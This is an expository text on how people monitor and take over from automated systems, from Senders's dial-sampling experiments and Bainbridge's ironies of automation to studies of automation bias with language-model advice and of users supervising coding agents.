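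A load below 100 per cent does not guarantee that the observer sees everything in time, because two dials may need a look at the same moment. Senders and colleagues proposed treating dials as customers in a queue. If demands arrive at random and every glance takes 0.4 seconds, standard queueing theory puts the average wait at

load × 0.4 / (2 × (1 − load))

This wait is 0.8 seconds at 80 per cent load and 4.8 seconds at 96 per cent. So on a panel that looks almost manageable by the simple sum, a needle can be out of range for several seconds before anyone looks at it.

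In a refinement of the model, observers who only want to know whether a needle has passed a limit can use the last reading to decide when to look next. Let ρ be the correlation between the needle's position now and its position t seconds later, σ the standard deviation of its position, Y the last reading and L the limit. The expected position is ρY, with a spread of σ√(1 − ρ²), and the observer should look again when the chance that the needle is past L reaches some small value. With a limit of 2σ, a tolerable chance of 1 per cent and a correlation that decays as e^(−t/10), the observer can wait 6.7 seconds after seeing the needle at the centre, but only 1.3 seconds after seeing it halfway to the limit.

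### Six dials and five students

To test the simple model, Senders and colleagues trained five high-school students to watch six dials. The needles wandered with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles a second, for a total of 1.20. At 0.4 seconds a glance, this was a 96 per cent load. The students pressed a silent switch whenever a needle went more than 40 units either side of zero. After they had practised for ten hours, a film camera running at 12 frames a second recorded where they looked.

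Two successive looks at the same dial appear as one on the film, so the researchers added the expected number of such pairs to the counts. Equipment faults spoiled two students' records. The average results for the other three were as follows.

| Bandwidth (cycles a second) | Looks a second the model requires | Looks a second, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
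| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The students looked more often at faster dials, as the model predicts, but each extra cycle of bandwidth brought only 1.34 extra looks instead of two. They looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as they needed to and at the fastest one too seldom. Senders and colleagues suggested that people forget a reading within the 10 or 15 seconds that a slow dial allows between looks. They also suspected that their signals, made by adding sine waves, were predictable enough to let the students relax. With truly random signals, two of the students came closer to the model. They looked at the fastest dial, which had a bandwidth of 0.64 cycles per second, about 1.16 times a second, while the model required 1.28.

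Other variations were less successful. The researchers tried to make some dials harder to read by removing most of the scale marks, but glances at those dials lasted no longer than glances at the others, so the formula for glance time remained untested. In another experiment, two of the needles moved with a correlation of 0.9. Only one of the five students noticed the correlation, and the students gave the two dials together nearly as much attention as they would have given two independent ones.

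Senders and colleagues acknowledged a deeper mismatch between the theorem and the students' task. The theorem gives how often a signal must be read to reconstruct it, but the students only had to report when a needle passed a limit. The two tasks require the same division of looks among the needles only if all the needles swing equally widely and have equally distant limits. That was nearly true in the experiment, but it isn't true of a real panel.

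### Pilots in a simulator

Three years later, Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) ran the test on real pilots. In *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, they used electrodes to record the eye movements of three pilots flying a Link trainer, a ground-based flight simulator. They calculated each instrument's bandwidth from its recorded deviations, used this to predict what share of the pilot's attention the instrument should get, and compared the prediction with the share it got.

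The correlations ranged from −0.49 to 0.95. In level flight and descent, one pilot followed the model closely, with correlations of 0.83 or above, while another barely followed it. The worst results came from one pilot's final approach, where the correlation was negative in every run.

Senders and colleagues offer a convincing reason for the negative values. Their model describes someone who only watches, but these pilots were also flying. A pilot who attends closely to an instrument corrects each deviation while it is small, so the record shows little movement, which in the model means that the instrument needed little attention. Powers later used the same effect to find out which bar a person was controlling.

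Even the high correlations need some caution, because they cover only five to eight instruments and the heading indicator often took about half of the attention. A model that ranks the heading indicator first will score well whatever it predicts about the rest.

Jaime Carbonell's more elaborate model did better. It assumes that at each moment the pilot looks at the instrument that would be riskiest to ignore, given how likely it is to pass its limit and how much that would matter. Where the simple model's correlation was 0.19, Carbonell's was 0.99. This was partly because his model relied on what the pilots said about their own limits and how much passing them would matter, which a designer cannot learn for a cockpit that nobody has flown. For such cases Senders and colleagues still recommended the simple model.

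An independent check by Clement, Graham and Best (1967), at McRuer's company in California, was less favourable to the model. They used eye movements that Fitts and others had recorded in real aircraft around 1950, and estimated each instrument's bandwidth by analysing the pilot and aircraft as a control loop. They found "no obviously unique correlation" between bandwidth and how often pilots looked at an instrument. For the artificial horizon and the direction indicator, they were more inclined to assume a constant rate of about 0.4 looks a second. Their bandwidths were also estimates, because nobody had recorded what the instruments showed, so the result counts against the model but does not refute it.

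### Too little to watch

Senders's method is most useful for finding overload. Senders and colleagues assumed that the operator was at peak load, and wrote in 1966 that the underloaded case was harder to analyse and "for many practical applications of less importance". In their 1969 report they assumed that the chance of a failure equals the chance that two signals need attention at once. This implies that an observer with only one display to watch, and no internal or external distractions, should detect almost everything, as they had already concluded in 1966.

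Mackworth's observers had one source and missed a quarter of the signals after the first half-hour. This only partly contradicts Senders and colleagues, who excluded internal distractions, which a bored observer has plenty of. But those distractions were what worried the critics of monitoring jobs. Even if a calculation of load shows that an operator has enough time to watch, the operator may not use that time for watching.

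Because of a fault in the dial experiment, the needle meant to move fastest stayed still throughout one student's recording. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second, 9 in the third, and not at all in the tenth. She divided the time she saved fairly evenly among the other five dials. By the model's standard she behaved well, because a needle that never moves creates no uncertainty. But if it had begun to move in the eleventh minute, she might have taken a long time to notice. Operators can learn to stop checking an automatic system in the same way when it works perfectly for months.

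Detection depends on more than looking. In Senders's experiments of 1954, the pattern of looks settled within two or three hours of practice, but detection kept improving for about 20 hours. Clement and colleagues summarise a study by Mackworth, Kaplan and Metlay in which six people watched for half-second pauses in a slowly turning pointer. Those who looked more often detected more pauses, with a correlation of 0.83. With only six people, this result is suggestive at best, and it leaves about a third of the variation in detection unexplained.

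### When the machine gives advice

Once computers began to watch the instruments, the operator had to check a machine that was usually right. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the engine gauges was their only task, they noticed nearly all of the failures. This fits the case of the dead dial, since people moved their attention to where it seemed to be needed.

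Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how automated aids affect decisions in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simple flight task watched gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer that announced most of the important changes. When the computer failed to announce a change, 59 per cent of its users responded, compared with 97 per cent of students who had no computer. Many users also followed the computer's wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them. Accepting a machine's wrong advice in this way is called automation bias.

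Recent experiments have replaced the gauges with text from language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI six written cases, with a language model's advice on each. They randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive advice with planted errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 per cent. The random assignment allows the researchers to attribute the difference to the bad advice. The trial did not establish how often doctors miss errors in ordinary practice.

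In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave more than 1,300 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 15 when the assistant was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate the effect. In Mackworth's clock test, feedback had prevented most of the decline, but his observers already knew what a long step looked like. Someone who cannot solve a puzzle may learn from feedback that the last answer was wrong and still be unable to judge the next one.

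The effort required to disagree also matters. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions. Reviewers accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they reported. The clerk whose terminal made refusals slow was in the same position. In signal detection terms, the extra work raises the reviewer's criterion for objecting.

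All three experiments probably make people look better at detecting errors than they are, because the researchers planted many errors to have enough to measure. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If readers of AI output behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of errors as the systems improve and errors become rarer, although there will be fewer errors to miss. In 1,000 answers, they would miss 35 errors if half the answers were wrong and the miss rate was 7 per cent, but three if ten answers were wrong and the miss rate was 30 per cent.

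### How people supervise coding agents

Experiments cannot show what people do when nobody has planted a fault, so researchers need records of real work. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, produce many such records. By default, many agents ask permission before changing a file or running a command. The user can approve each action, let the agent proceed without asking, or interrupt it.

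In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its agent Claude Code let it approve all of its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

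That would be a sensible strategy, like that of Senders's observer, who looks again only when the uncertainty has grown. But there could be other explanations for the figures. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing. Once they switch approvals off, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if vigilance did not. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who had bad results may have stopped using the agent before they became experienced. Users also sometimes interrupt just to add information, rather than because of an error.

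A high approval rate is equally ambiguous. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Suppose that ten requests in a thousand are harmful. A careful user might refuse all ten along with 60 harmless ones, while a careless user who refuses 70 at random will stop fewer than one harmful request on average. Both have approved 93 per cent, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, just as Broadbent and Gregory had to count false alarms as well as hits. The logs record how people behave at work, but not which requests were harmful, unless somebody judges the actions afterwards.

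Senders's sum still helps to estimate how much of a user's time it takes to check agents' requests. The load is the number of requests that arrive per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes to check. If each agent makes one request a minute and a proper check takes 30 seconds, one agent takes half of the user's attention, two take all of it, and three would take 150 per cent. With three agents, the user must let them wait, approve some requests unread, or read them all less carefully.

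### Errors in fluent text

A needle that can leave its range is easy to supervise. The limit is marked on the dial, so an observer who knows nothing about engines can check the needle against it in a glance of 0.4 seconds. The needle also moves continuously, so an observer who sees it near the limit knows to look again soon.

A false sentence in a fluent report has almost none of these properties. It looks like the true sentences around it, so the reader has to know the subject or look the matter up, which may take longer than writing the sentence would have. The reader also has no bandwidth from which to work out how often to check, because a correct paragraph gives little assurance about the next one. The false sentence is more like the long step on Mackworth's clock, a rare event that closely resembles the ordinary ones, except that Mackworth's observers knew exactly what they were looking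 for.

Some errors do build up gradually. An agent that misunderstands its task at the start will often move further from what the user wanted with every step, and a user who reads the plan early can catch the mistake with little effort. Users can also add tests, which set clear limits that the agent's text lacks. A failed test is as easy to see as a gauge needle in the red. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and if the same agent wrote both the program and the test, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Swain developed his formulas for dependence for this situation.

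## Can a person take over from an automatic system in time?

Operators who notice that an automatic system has failed still need permission to take control, enough time to do it, up-to-date knowledge of the machine's state, and practised skill. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had full control of the aircraft and more than four minutes before it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. But French investigators concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, and the two copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

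### A code for the controls

Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, aboard a Vostok spacecraft that flew automatically. In an emergency, a cosmonaut could manually turn the craft to the right attitude and fire the rocket that would bring it down, but could do nothing else by hand. On Gagarin's flight, engineers locked the manual orientation controls behind a three-digit code because they feared that weightlessness might drive him mad and that he would override the automatic programme (Isachenkov, 2011).

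According to Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, the engineers debated whether to give Gagarin the code that unlocked manual control or radio it to him if he needed it. Radioing it would have made manual control depend on a link that the same emergency might break. They put the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin. Two people separately told him the number before launch so that he would not have to waste time opening the envelope.

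Nobody had evidence that a cosmonaut would lose his mind in orbit. The leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovskii, wanted to give Gagarin more to do, but Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, wanted him to touch nothing. Korolev had to personally assure the Soviet leadership of Gagarin's stability.

*Mercury*, the first American spacecraft to carry people, could also fly itself, but its instrument panel had 56 switches to Vostok's four. Astronauts could, for example, separate the craft from its booster by hand, or drop a faulty main parachute and open the backup. Soviet cosmonauts asked for manual control of their backup parachute too, but the designers refused. Gerovitch's *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut* points out that American astronauts insisted on the same control. They continued to press for manual control on later spacecraft. Mindell's book on the Apollo programme describes how the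 commander took over from the automatic system before touchdown on all six Moon landings.

Gerovitch traces the automation of the Soviet Vostok spacecraft to a bargain with the military. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of Korolev's designers, won approval for a piloted craft by promising that it could also fly unmanned as a reconnaissance satellite. It therefore had to be fully automatic, and the engineers added manual controls afterwards, largely to reassure the cosmonaut that he could save himself. A common explanation, which *Computing in the Soviet Space Program* repeats, is that American spacecraft grew out of aviation, with its trust in pilots, and Soviet ones out of artillery and rocketry. Gerovitch finds this too simple, because Korolev had designed gliders and a rocket designer, Mikhail Tikhonravov, argued for making Vostok's controls completely manual.

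Cosmonauts also had little say in the design, because the Air Force trained them while a different ministry built the spacecraft. Later, designers moved the manual controls to make room for new equipment. The move nearly caused a disaster on Voskhod 2 in March 1965, when an error in a mathematical model made the automatic system shut down the engines that turned the craft. Ground controllers told the crew to turn it manually. Pavel Beliaev could not reach the controls from his seat, so he took off his helmet and lay across both seats, while Alexei Leonov held him down to stop him floating in front of the sight. They then had to return to their seats to balance the craft before firing the rocket.

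The crew took 30 or 40 seconds to get back to their seats. A craft in low orbit passes over about 7.5 kilometres of ground each second, so this delay alone moved the landing point by about 225 to 300 kilometres. They came down in thick forest and spent two nights in the snow. The investigators at first criticised both the cabin's design and the crew's breaches of the rules, then dropped one criticism in exchange for dropping the other. This may have been convenient for everyone, but it removed the main reason for the slow takeover from the final report.

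Some operators have taken control without permission. Price and Pulliam's *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* reports that operators and pilots repeatedly defeated their automatic systems so they could control things by hand. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

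### The flights that pilots saved

American test pilots had numbers to support their case for manual control. The X-15 was a rocket aircraft released in midair from a B-52 bomber, and most of its flights lasted about ten minutes. In *X-15 pilot-in-the-loop and redundancy evaluation*, Nagel (1961) set out to measure what the pilot and the backup systems contributed. The completed study covered every malfunction after the bomber's take-off for the first 47 free flights. For each one, the analysts estimated what would have happened with only a pilot, with only backup systems, and with neither.

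*X-15 reliability experience* (Spencer, 1992) reprints a summary by the engineer Robert Hoey. According to Hoey, with neither a pilot nor backup systems, there would have been 11 more aborted missions and 15 lost aircraft. More than half of the flights would have failed, and the programme only ever had three aircraft. Adding only a pilot or only backups would have helped little, because a pilot without a second system has nothing to switch to, and an automatic switch responds only to failures that its designer foresaw. Hoey's example of an unforeseen failure is a 1964 flight on which the nose wheel came down at four and a half times the speed of sound, and the pilot still landed safely.

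Boeing made a similar study of 60 flights of its unmanned BOMARC missile and got nearly the same results. This is useful support because Boeing started from a machine with no pilot and asked what a pilot would have added. But the two groups had agreed on their ground rules, so any mistake in those rules would affect both results.

The count doesn't show how many flights the pilot saved, because the pilot and the backups were valuable mainly in combination. It also relies on forecasts about aircraft that nobody built. Engineers who planned to leave out the pilot would presumably have designed the rest of the aircraft differently, with more automatic protection. The total also depends on the counting rules. NASA's figure for the first 44 flights was 13 failures avoided by the pilot and backups together, half of the 26 in Hoey's summary. The study ended in January 1962, so it doesn't include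 the programme's one fatal crash, in 1967, in which the pilot probably confused two readings on an instrument and let the aircraft turn sideways at the start of re-entry.

The X-15's pilots had rehearsed each flight on a simulator, and they were already flying with their hands on the controls when something went wrong. Their record is good evidence for keeping a skilled person in the loop, but we can learn very little from it about whether someone who has watched an automatic system for six hours can suddenly take over.

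### When a damper fails

Even a pilot who is already flying needs time to adjust when the aircraft starts to handle differently. Many fast aircraft have a stability augmentation system, which senses the aircraft's swings and moves the control surfaces to damp them. If it fails, the aircraft responds differently to the same movement of the stick.

The crossover model shows why this is dangerous. Suppose an aircraft with a working damper behaves like the K/s machine, so the pilot can move the stick in proportion to the error, with a delay of 0.14 seconds. The damper then fails, leaving a K/s² machine. This accumulates the stick's movement twice, which makes the aircraft's swings lag the stick by 180°, and the pilot's delay adds a little more lag. The pilot's corrections now make the swings grow, and responding more gently only slows the growth. With a combined gain of 3, the swings double about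 every three and a half seconds until the pilot starts to respond to the error's rate of change.

David Weir, who went on to study such failures for NASA with Walter Johnson in 1968, divided the pilot's response into four phases. Before the failure, the pilot uses a rule that suits the aircraft. He briefly keeps using it afterwards because he has not yet detected the change. Once he detects it, he makes large, abrupt movements to reduce the error quickly. When the error and its rate of change are small enough, he settles into a new rule that suits the altered aircraft.

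In laboratory tests with simple machines, people adapted within 0.4 to 0.8 seconds of a change, and their error returned to its usual level after one to three seconds. They took considerably longer if the control reversed direction and changed in strength at the same time. Because they were already tracking a target and the changes were simple, these times are close to the fastest that can be expected.

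The second phase can be enough to lose an aircraft. When NASA researchers simulated the sudden failure of a pitch damper, the pilot and aircraft together became unstable at once. The researchers could predict the instability fairly well by assuming that the pilot kept using his old rule. They made the same calculation for an in-flight failure in which the pilot had completely lost control. The aircraft still had some natural damping, but the pilot's corrections cancelled it. He might have done better to let go of the stick for a moment, but he could not have known that.

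People who are not already in control take much longer. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of an automated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. Even with nothing else to do, the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. There was no emergency, so some probably did not hurry. Still, the car would travel about 800 metres in 26 seconds. A designer who allowed only for the average driver would leave slower ones too little time.

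### Bainbridge's ironies

These times cover taking hold of the controls and steadying the machine. In a chemical plant or power station, the operator also has to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes this harder for the operator, who is still responsible for handling failures.

Her argument begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Designers make errors too, and the operator has to deal with the results. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often with little support, and they include taking over when the automatic system fails.

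Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge drew on studies collected by Elwyn Edwards and Frank Lees in 1974, in which process operators moved a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments, and the output moved quickly and smoothly to the new level. When inexperienced operators made the change, the output swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge reasoned that physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may now control it no better than an inexperienced operator.

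An expert operator knows roughly what each adjustment will do and can make it without waiting to see the result. An operator who is out of practice has to wait, as a novice does, and if the output then looks wrong, cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was poor. Correcting a poor adjustment adds work when the plant is probably behaving strangely and the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

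Diagnosis requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, and people retain that knowledge by using it. Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practice would give operators facts they could not fully understand or easily recall. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

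The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. According to Bainbridge's earlier research, operators keep in mind their predictions and decisions about the process rather than its raw readings. Building this picture takes time, so operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift began. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system within a minute has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

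Written procedures help only with the failures that their writers foresaw. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. In the Soviet space programme, for example, the training manual called repetition the main method, and designers followed the advice of Igor Poletaev, a leading Soviet cyberneticist, that a person makes fewer errors the more he works like an automaton. Cosmonauts complained that this left them no room to plan their own actions. Yet the cosmonauts Beliaev and Leonov survived because they improvised a way of working the controls.

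Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automatic systems may require the most operator training. Suppose operators have to take over a plant ten times a year and five crews share the shifts. Each crew then averages two takeovers a year. If better automation reduces the total to one takeover every two years, each crew averages one every ten years. The plant is much safer in normal running, but the crew on shift may never have dealt with a real failure.

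### Do people lose the skill?

The weakest part of this argument was the claim that operators lose skill when a system is automated. The process-control studies compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but did not follow experts through years of automation to see whether they got worse.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The study had few pilots and no earlier measurements, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. But it suggests that Bainbridge was right to worry about operators losing knowledge, though she worried too much about their manual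 skills.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they carried out without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

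Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If three months with AI made doctors this experienced so much worse without it, skill fades much faster than most people would expect. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

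Detection was also lower when doctors used AI, which supports this doubt. In the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI arrived. AI raises detection in most trials, so if the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, examinations with AI should have done at least as well as the earlier ones. Something else probably lowered detection in both groups, unless the doctors had become careless with AI as well. In the later period, detection rates with and without AI differed by only 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. The study gives good reason to look for skill loss in medicine but does not prove it.

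Evidence about learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who uses AI. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learned an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. That half finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, which someone taking over from a coding agent would have to do. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

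This supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations more than her worry about experts, because the programmers failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. The evidence comes from a single task and a quiz straight afterwards. It is unknown whether the gap persists over years of work, and the gap would matter only if someone will still have to take over.

### Easier takeovers, and doing without them

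Designers can do a good deal to help by making faults obvious sooner. Engineers have long praised systems that fail gracefully, losing performance gradually instead of all at once. Bainbridge objected that a gradual failure is hard to notice and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump slowly loses power, for example, a controller may keep the flow steady for ten minutes by opening a valve. An operator watching the flow learns of the fault only when the valve is fully open and the flow starts to fall. An alarm that sounds when the valve has used half of its remaining travel would give five minutes' warning, making the failure obvious even though its effects are gradual.

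Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time on each shift. Where they can't do this, they need a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so she wanted operators to practise solving problems in training, including unlikely ones that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not.

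The X-15 programme shows the limits of simulator practice. In the early simulator, pilots could control the aircraft at steep angles with its dampers off. In flight, they could not control it above about 8°, and re-entry from the highest flights required more than 17°. The simulator had left out some smaller aerodynamic effects, and pilots who were in no danger had accepted motions that alarmed them in the air. The engineers removed part of the tail and added a backup damper so that pilots would seldom face the problem, instead of training them harder to handle it.

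Automation can also leave an operator better prepared for an emergency. In a 1981 study that Bainbridge cites, Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot reported planning less deeply in bad weather, probably because the autopilot was dealing with it. The pilots reported planning more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, and the researchers thought this was because the pilots did not have to fly at the same time. A designer may therefore do better to automate the steering while the operator diagnoses the fault than to hand back everything at once.

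Many automatic systems don't need a person to take over, because they can stop safely and with little disruption. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, the car can wait and send a request to remote staff, who give advice but don't drive it. The staff need to understand the scene, but they don't need a driver's reflexes. This works only where a stopped car is not a danger, which is usually true on a side street but rarely on a railway crossing.

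An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and some reactors can fail too quickly for anyone to respond. For such cases, Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time the operator has. If the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. If there is less time, thoroughly practised responses may hold the process steady long enough for the operator to think. If the failure takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the process.

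## Does comparing people with machines tell a designer who should do what?

Bainbridge's advice on failures depends on how much time the operator has to respond. The Fitts list leaves out this available time because Fitts's group compared how well people and machines perform each function. Jordan thought designers should not make that comparison at all, because people and machines complement each other.

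If comparing people with machines is enough to decide who should do a job, giving it to the better performer should produce a result that is hard to improve on. If people and machines complement each other, a well-matched pair should do better than either alone. Since about 2020, researchers have run many experiments that measure people, machines and pairs on the same task.

### Why the Fitts list lasted

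De Winter and Dodou used Google Scholar to count the studies that mention the list, cite the 1951 report or use the nickname MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), which first appeared in 1970. They found citations throughout the sixty years. According to a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions that they cite, the list and its variants were still the most widely used method of function allocation.

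Their explanation treats the list as a scientific theory of the decisions designers have already made. They judge it by six criteria from cognitive science: whether its assumptions are plausible, whether it agrees with what is known, whether its parts make sense, how simple it is, how well it fits existing data and how well it predicts new cases. They think it meets all six. Engineers have mostly automated data collection and routine control and left diagnosis and planning to people, as one would expect from the list. More detailed methods tend to apply to very few tasks. One model from 2008 uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate when a car should delay a message to its driver, but it doesn't help with any other task.

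This defends the list better as a description than as a guide. Part of the fit is inevitable, because engineers seldom give a machine a job it does badly. De Winter and Dodou also count cost among the ways a machine can surpass a person, which makes exceptions harder to find, but there are some. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, points out that aircraft have for years been able to land themselves more precisely and smoothly than pilots can. Pilots still make most airline landings by hand.

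Fitts himself lost faith in the list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make one, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also reasoned, a year before Jordan, that engineers can presumably build a machine for any function that psychologists understand, so a lasting human advantage only shows how little psychologists know. De Winter and Dodou answer that the list credits people with abilities nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning, but this answer fails once somebody builds a machine with those abilities.

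### What changes when a machine takes over a job

Sidney Dekker and David Woods had attacked the list nine years before this defence, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). They rejected the assumption that a designer can hand part of a job to a machine and leave the rest unchanged. Automation changes how people work, and they have to adapt their skills and routines, so a table of the present strengths of people and machines describes a job that will no longer exist. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

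One change is easy to foresee, because somebody has to check the machine. Critics call the belief that a machine can simply replace a person's work the "substitution myth". *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* offers systems engineers a template that adds the work of supervision whenever they move a task to a machine. The effect can be large. If a task takes t minutes by hand, checking the machine's version takes c minutes, and a share e of its results need f minutes of correction, then

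time saved per item = t − (c + e·f)

Suppose a machine takes over work that a clerk does in ten minutes per application, and the clerk checks its results. If checking takes four minutes and one result in ten needs 15 minutes of correction, the machine saves an average of 4.5 minutes per application, less than half of the ten it would save if it simply replaced the clerk. If the clerk has to read the whole application to check the result, which takes nine minutes, the machine adds an average of half a minute.

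The calculation supports Dekker and Woods on substitution but counts against their claim that quantitative allocation does not work because the effects of automation are qualitative. A designer can estimate how much work checking will take, but it is much harder to estimate what the clerk will still know after five years of checking. The 1951 report similarly warned that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without an adequate understanding of the traffic just before it, and urged "great caution" in assuming that people can take over from a failed machine.

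De Winter and Dodou object that advice about cooperation is hard to prove wrong and does not tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. Christoffersen and Woods had partly answered these objections in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), where they asked for two properties: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. A researcher can test both, for instance by stopping a simulation and asking the operator to predict the machine's next action. But these tests apply to a machine somebody has already decided to build, so the decision to automate still needs some other basis.

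### Ten levels instead of two columns

Sheridan, who had worked on remote manipulators with Ferrell, took up underwater vehicles in the 1970s. Divers were reaching the limit of safe working depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them. Some underwater jobs were the same every time but many varied, so full automation and full manual control were both poor choices. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a scale of arrangements between the two, which has ten levels in its best-known form.

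| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
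| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A coding agent that asks permission for every command works at level 5. When the user switches approvals off, it works at about level 7.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An air traffic system might collect radar data with no human involvement, suggest one way to separate two aircraft, and leave the controller to give the order. Ten levels at each of four stages give a designer 10,000 possible combinations in principle. The designer chooses among them by considering first how each would affect the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong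 action would be.

Parasuraman and colleagues agree at least partly with Dekker and Woods. They accept that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they make those changes the main test of a design. But a level of automation records who has the authority to act, not whether a person can use that authority. Level 6 includes both a driver with five seconds to veto a manoeuvre and a plant operator with half an hour to veto a change of output.

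The scale also suggests that whatever the computer gains, the person loses. In January 2009, birds stopped both engines of an Airbus over New York, and the captain decided to land on the Hudson River. Cummings points out that the aircraft's computers worked out the best gliding speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain. The captain could concentrate on where to land because the computers were doing so much of the flying. Separate levels for deciding and acting would record who did what, but not that the computers' work made the captain's possible.

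Jamieson and Skraaning replied to the researcher David Kaber's comments on the evidence for such models. They agreed with him that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can therefore differ from what researchers see there. Cummings is less critical, and thinks that nobody meant the levels as rigid design criteria and that they gave engineers a language for discussing competing designs.

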